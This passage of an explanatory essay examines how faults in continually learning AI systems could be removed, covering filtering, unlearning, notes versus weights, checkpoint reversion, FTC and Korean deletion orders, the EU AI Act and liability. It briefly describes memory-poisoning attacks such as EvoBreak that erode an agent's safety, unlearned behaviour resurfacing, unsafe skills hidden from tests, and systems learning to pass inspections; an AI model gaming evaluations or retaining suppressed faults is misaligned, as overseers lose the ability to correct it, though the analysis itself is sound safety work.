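Retraining the weights is harder. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how AI systems could learn at work without new breakthroughs, argues that even a month's work at one company provides very little training data. Training on it usually either damages what the model already knew (catastrophic forgetting) or changes the model only slightly. Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many programmers, which a single customer could not do.

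Filtering can fail even with plenty of data, because a fault may not come from any record that looks bad. CodeBot's growing readiness to comply, for example, came from ordinary complaints. Chen and colleagues describe an attack, EvoBreak, that exploits the same weakness by giving an agent several experiences that are each harmless but together weaken its safety. A filter that checks one record at a time would let all of them through.

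Checking where a lesson came from can help. In another experiment covered by the survey, attackers supplied three of the 30 records from which an agent wrote a new skill. A filter that required support from different sources blocked all 25 faulty skills it was tested on. But attackers who worked together could imitate independent sources, and the filter would not stop a bad habit that many honest customers encouraged.

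The records also contain the faulty agent's own behaviour. If the company removes every conversation in which the agent promised a refund, it loses much of what the agent learned about late parcels. If it keeps them, the restored agent may learn that such promises end complaints quickly. Staff could rewrite the agent's replies and keep the customers' messages, but the later messages would still be reactions to a refund that the rewritten replies don't offer.

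### Unlearning within the weights

Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour without retraining the model from scratch. Developers typically give the model examples of what it should forget and what it should still be able to do, then adjust the weights until it fails on the first set and does well on the second. If this worked perfectly, it would remove the fault and keep everything else the model had learned.

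The developers first have to know what the system should forget and what it should keep. When a skill is stored in weights, Zhao and colleagues use the record of what the skill learned from to separate the two. They return the skill to use only if it passes tests of both what it has forgotten and what it can still do. If the record is missing or the two can't be separated, the whole skill has to be removed.

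Changing one behaviour can also disturb others. *ANNEAL* cites research on model editing, where developers who make repeated edits must trade off how reliably a change works against the model's other abilities and its safety. A patch that removes the refund habit might make the agent refuse refunds that customers are entitled to.

The fault may also persist undetected. Chen and colleagues warn that an unlearned behaviour can still appear when a user words a request differently, and can return after further training, though they give no figure for how often this happens.

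In a 2024 experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other facts from the set, which they could not have guessed from the retraining. This suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it. However, the methods tested are now two years old, and a habit may not respond to unlearning the way a fact does.

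The return of a suppressed fault is a particular concern for a system that learns on the job, because it trains on new work every day. A frozen model returns to its old behaviour only if someone trains it again. If customers still reward the support agent for promising refunds, ordinary use could bring that behaviour back after engineers have suppressed it.

A test immediately after the repair can't rule this out. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which all 21 agent set-ups wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a new session. The other six looked safe in that test even though their unsafe skills remained in storage. The survey found little research that tests agents again after they resume learning. One exception, a test called Bemula, measures whether an agent relearns information that a user asked it to forget, but it deals with text memory.

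### Whether notes can hold everything an agent learns

How well owners can remove a fault without losing good learning depends on where future systems store what they learn. If notes can hold the important skills, owners can read and correct the notes and copy the good ones into an older version. If important skills exist only in weights, owners will have to rely on adapters, retraining and unlearning, which separate good learning from bad much less precisely.

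Patel doubts that AI systems can do whole jobs as well as people if they only write notes for their next session, and uses the saxophone students to explain why. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further, arguing that open-ended continual learning is impossible without weight updates. But an agent that takes over an existing job may not need open-ended learning in Byrnes's sense, because it mostly has to learn how one company does things.

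The saxophone comparison may also make notes look weaker than they are. A beginner cannot follow written advice on breathing and finger movements without practising first. A language model deployed at a company can already write, program and answer complaints, so its notes only need to cover what is different about that company. The comparison fits better when the job depends on thousands of small judgments that nobody has put into words.

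*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how an agent could keep learning using text alone. After each task, it would write short memories that it always keeps in view and longer documents that it can look up. If it can read a million tokens at once, reserves half of them for the current task, and adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, it would run out of room after 50 days. According to the essay, a better model should be available by then to take over the notes and condense them. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year.

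In this view, new models improve general ability, and notes supply knowledge of a particular workplace. Customers with personal weight updates might have to repeat the training whenever a new model came out, while notes would carry over. Epoch AI's board-game results fit this account, because a better model helped more than extra practice. Engram's gains from training weights fit Patel's account.

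Letta, a company that develops agents with text memory, expects systems to learn both by storing text and by updating their weights. It argues that people can easily inspect text, move it to another model and return to an earlier version, while large models have too many weights to save a full copy after every update. But text takes up room in a model's context window and costs money to process, so Letta predicts that developers will eventually train agents' weights on the agents' notes.

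Combining notes with weights trained on them could preserve some of the advantages of text if the notes remained the master copy. The company could correct the refund note, discard the weights trained on the old version and retrain from the corrected notes. The advantage would disappear if the agent also learned directly from its work, because the weights would then contain things the notes did not.

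Developers can also store more of what a system learns as text from the start. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and had a second model write better instructions for it, based on examples of its answers and their scores. People can read the strategies in these instructions and delete the bad ones. The method doesn't yet match training the weights, and a single set of instructions may be too short to hold every useful strategy.

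### Whether an early lead for text memory would last

Text memory reached products first, and that may make a later move to weight updates costly. Companies are building tools that let agents share files, and their engineers find faults by reading those files. Much of this would stop working if agents stored their learning in weights. A weight-based system would have to be enough of an improvement to justify replacing the tools and losing the ability to read what an agent had learned.

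Pierson described increasing returns of this kind in politics, but here they would make individual systems easier to reverse. The more a company invested in tools for reading and correcting notes, the less it would want a system whose learning it could not inspect. Developers already have a similar reason to keep models reasoning in readable language, because they use that reasoning to find errors.

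The early lead could still disappear. If weight updates let an agent do jobs it could not do with notes, the extra income might easily pay for new tools. Letta's plan to train weights from notes would also make switching to weight updates cheaper, since companies could use the notes they already had.

Notes can also become hard to read even if they are still text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write better memories, with a penalty for length, but acknowledges that this could push them towards dense notes that people struggle to understand. The company could still restore last month's file, but its staff could no longer pick out the note about refunds.

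## Reversals ordered by regulators, and rules for systems that keep learning

The owner of a learning system usually decides whether to revert it, and loses what the system has learned by doing so. A regulator that orders a company to delete a model loses nothing, so regulators should be more willing than owners to undo what a system has learned. Regulators in the United States and South Korea have ordered such deletions, but they did so to deal with improperly obtained data, not to fix a fault in how a system behaved.

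### What US orders made companies delete

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete improperly obtained personal data and any algorithms they had developed from it. This remedy is known as algorithmic disgorgement. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a history of the remedy by the law firm Mintz, gives FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's reasoning that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it.

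In the patch-or-revert model, valuable learning is a reason to keep the current system, but under Slaughter's reasoning its value is a gain the company has to give up. The orders also make it hard to carry the learning over to another model, because they cover any model the company developed even partly from the data.

The clearest case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos within 30 days, and to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads within 90 days.

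The company, since renamed Paravision, reported that it had complied. It had closed the app in September 2020 and, according to Biometric Update, released its replacement model the same month, about four months before the FTC announced the case. The company said the technology it was selling had not been trained on the app's photos. It therefore probably destroyed models it had already stopped selling, and most of the cost would have come earlier, when it built the replacement.

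The FTC's 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, may not have led to the destruction of any model. WW and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' permission. The settlement required them to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had identified such an algorithm or alleged that the companies had trained one.

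The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a system with something closer to accumulated state. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, comparing customers with a database that grew to tens of thousands of images. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff then followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people. Under the settlement proposed in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, tell its suppliers to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

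This system had learned little in eight years of use. Many of the images were poor, and Rite Aid did not track false matches or make sure that staff used a function for reporting them. Rite Aid had also stopped using the system about three years before the settlement. The FTC's announcements did not estimate what the models were worth in any of these cases, but none of the three companies seems to have lost a product it was still using and improving.

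### A Korean order against a model that kept learning

An order from South Korea comes closer to on-the-job learning. In January 2025 the country's data protection regulator, the PIPC (2025), told the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay data on all its users in 2018 to build the model. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent new data every day, covering about 40 million people, and Alipay used it to update the model. Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent for any of these transfers.

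Alipay therefore had to destroy a model that had been learning from live data for almost five years. Neither restoring an earlier checkpoint nor deleting part of what the model had learned would have satisfied the regulator, because even the first version came from the improperly shared data. The PIPC did not say what the model was worth. It fined Kakao Pay about $4.2 million and Apple about $1.7 million, while Alipay's sanction was the loss of the model. Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions, but a Seoul court ruled against it in June 2026, Edaily reported.

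The FTC has meanwhile become less inclined to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai. OkCupid agreed only to stop misrepresenting its privacy policies. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, then confirmed that it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them. Clarifai did not disclose how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

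On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", but that it remains available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) took this as a sign that the FTC might abandon deletion. Three months before the settlement, the FTC had cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it placed an undue burden on AI innovation, as *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) explains. The Rytr order did not involve deleting a model, but the same concern would apply more strongly to one that did.

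Regulators can avoid the problem by stopping a system from learning the wrong things. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's privacy regulator announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) covers the training of models, so it may encourage companies to keep what agents learn from messages in text memory, where mistakes are easier to correct. Other privacy rules still apply to that memory.

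### The EU's duty to correct or recall

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it, as appropriate.

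This lets the provider choose between patching and reverting, since the system would comply after either a successful patch or a return to an older checkpoint that met the rules. The provider can weigh the value of what the system has learned when it chooses, but it can't use that value as a reason to leave a known breach in place.

The word "immediately" may favor reverting over patching. OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o's previous version, whereas engineers may need weeks to design and test a patch to a model's weights. The provider could disable the system in the meantime, but the system would then do no work and learn nothing. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* makes a similar point about late releases. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a competitor that released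 its model in February would have gained four months of experience by June.

The duty did not yet apply in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July according to Cooley, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The support agent that promises refunds would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would not have this duty even then.

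### Changes approved in advance

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If everything a system learned on the job counted as a substantial modification, the system would need constant reassessment.

Article 43(4) of the Act avoids this for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. The provider of a benefits agent might specify which parts will learn, what data they will learn from, and how it will check that the agent still meets the requirements.

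For changes within the plan, the rule favours patching, because the provider can make them without a new assessment. But if an unplanned emergency patch affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose, the provider needs a new assessment, which takes time and money. Restoring a version that has already passed presumably wouldn't require one, so the rule may favour reverting when a fault is unexpected. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines on substantial modification, which could clarify this.

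The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have applied since August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises, later training by the original provider never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a support agent would need to learn one company's work. The guidelines therefore favour neither patching nor reverting.

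The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves some changes in advance too. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

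Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for tumours in scans, and the authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. If the software performs badly on one of those scanners, the plan makes patching quicker, because the manufacturer can retrain the software, run the agreed tests and release the result. If the retrained version fails the tests, the manufacturer has to keep the old one in use or take the software off that scanner. Fixing a fault outside the plan may require a new application, so returning to an authorised version could be faster.

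Plans of this kind work best when the provider can predict what the system will learn. If a support agent picks up a habit of promising refunds, no sensible plan would have included that change.

### Whether to write the rules now

Patel argues that governments should not yet lock in safety rules for AI. Many proposals rely on tests between the end of training and the start of deployment, but training would not end before deployment if a model learned every day from millions of sessions. Rules based on such tests could lock in an outdated way of controlling the risk. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections.

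Wilf-Townsend (2025) sees many of the same problems in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute will be a poor guide to what a model can do if it gains abilities in use. There could eventually be as many different models as users, and an audit before release would not cover what each one became.

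Wilf-Townsend concludes that lawmakers should prepare for such systems, even though they may never arrive. Regulators could monitor models continuously, examine individual customers' versions, or limit how developers allow models to change. Wilf-Townsend does not choose between these options, and warns that monitoring each customer's version could invade people's privacy.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes more specific proposals, though it acknowledges that none is fully developed. It does not discuss the choice between patching and reverting, but each proposal could affect that choice.

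- A limit on how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it goes further. To measure the drift, the company would have to keep the tested version, so it would always have a checkpoint to restore.
- Detailed logs of what the system learned in use. These would help engineers to find when a fault began and to rebuild the good learning after a reversion.
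- A separation between stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, and parts that learn. Engineers could then restore one without erasing the other, if developers can find a way to keep them apart.
- Continuous certification, in which regulators follow the system's behaviour as it changes. Earlier detection would leave less learning to lose.

Patel's inspections could have some of the same benefits if each one included a saved copy. Suppose a system in the patch-or-revert model passes a quarterly inspection at week 13 and fails the next at week 26. Restoring the week 13 copy would destroy about $19,800 of learning, compared with $92,600 for a copy from the first day. Carrying out the reversion would add $5,000, for a total of about $24,800, just under the $25,000 cost of patching. With monthly inspections and a clean copy from week 22, reverting would cost only about $8,700.

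The first inspections matter most. If a fault was there from the first day, reverting would still be cheaper for society at a week-four inspection, but not at week 13, when it would destroy learning worth about $72,700. The first quarterly inspection could therefore come too late for a new system. All of these figures assume that the inspection detects the fault.

Inspecting a system that keeps learning can also change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the system may learn from the tests how to pass them instead of becoming safe. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing a copy and then deleting it, so that the deployed system never learns from the test.

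Patel, Wilf-Townsend and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agree that a single test before release is not enough. They differ over whether lawmakers can write useful rules before knowing how the technology will work. The history of the AI Act gives some support to both sides. As Patel might have predicted, lawmakers had to amend the Act two years after publishing it, before its main high-risk rules had applied to anyone. But they managed to amend it, and Article 43(4) shows that from the beginning they had considered systems that keep learning.

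### Making the firm pay for harm to others

Liability leaves the decision with the firm but changes what the decision costs it. In the patch-or-revert model, the firm switches to patching too early for society because outsiders bear half of the $40,000 of harm that remains after a patch. If the law made the firm compensate them for a share *r* of their loss, its cut-off in weeks would be

−10 ln(1 − 0.2(1 + r))

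| Share of outsiders' harm that the firm pays for | Firm switches to patching after |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 weeks |
| Half | 3.6 weeks |
| All | 5.1 weeks |
| One and a half times | 6.9 weeks |

Full compensation makes the firm's cut-off the same as society's. Excessive damages make the cut-off too high, so the firm destroys learning that is worth more than the harm prevented by reverting the system. The firm is likely to pay too little, because many people never discover that an AI system harmed them or can't prove it. If only half of the harm led to a successful claim, courts would have to award double damages to bring the firm's cut-off to 5.1 weeks.

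Another rule would make the firm liable only if it was negligent. Suppose a court found the firm negligent if it patched when reverting would have cost society less. To avoid paying damages, the firm would revert until week 5.1 and patch after that, which is the same cut-off. But outsiders would still bear their half of the harm after the cut-off, because patching would then count as reasonable. The court would also need to know what the system's learning was worth, which the firm would have an interest in exaggerating.

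It may be unclear who should pay. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The insurance agent caused the change but may be unable to detect it. The developer knows far more about such risks but did not control what the model learned from its user. Liability would influence the choice between patching and reverting only if it fell on someone who could make that choice or pressure the company that does.

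Liability for harm also can't correct a bias towards reverting. If a supplier bears little of the loss when learning is erased, making it pay for all the harm would give it even more reason to revert. To correct the bias, it would need to compensate its customers for the lost learning, or let them take their agents' memory with them before it restored the old version.
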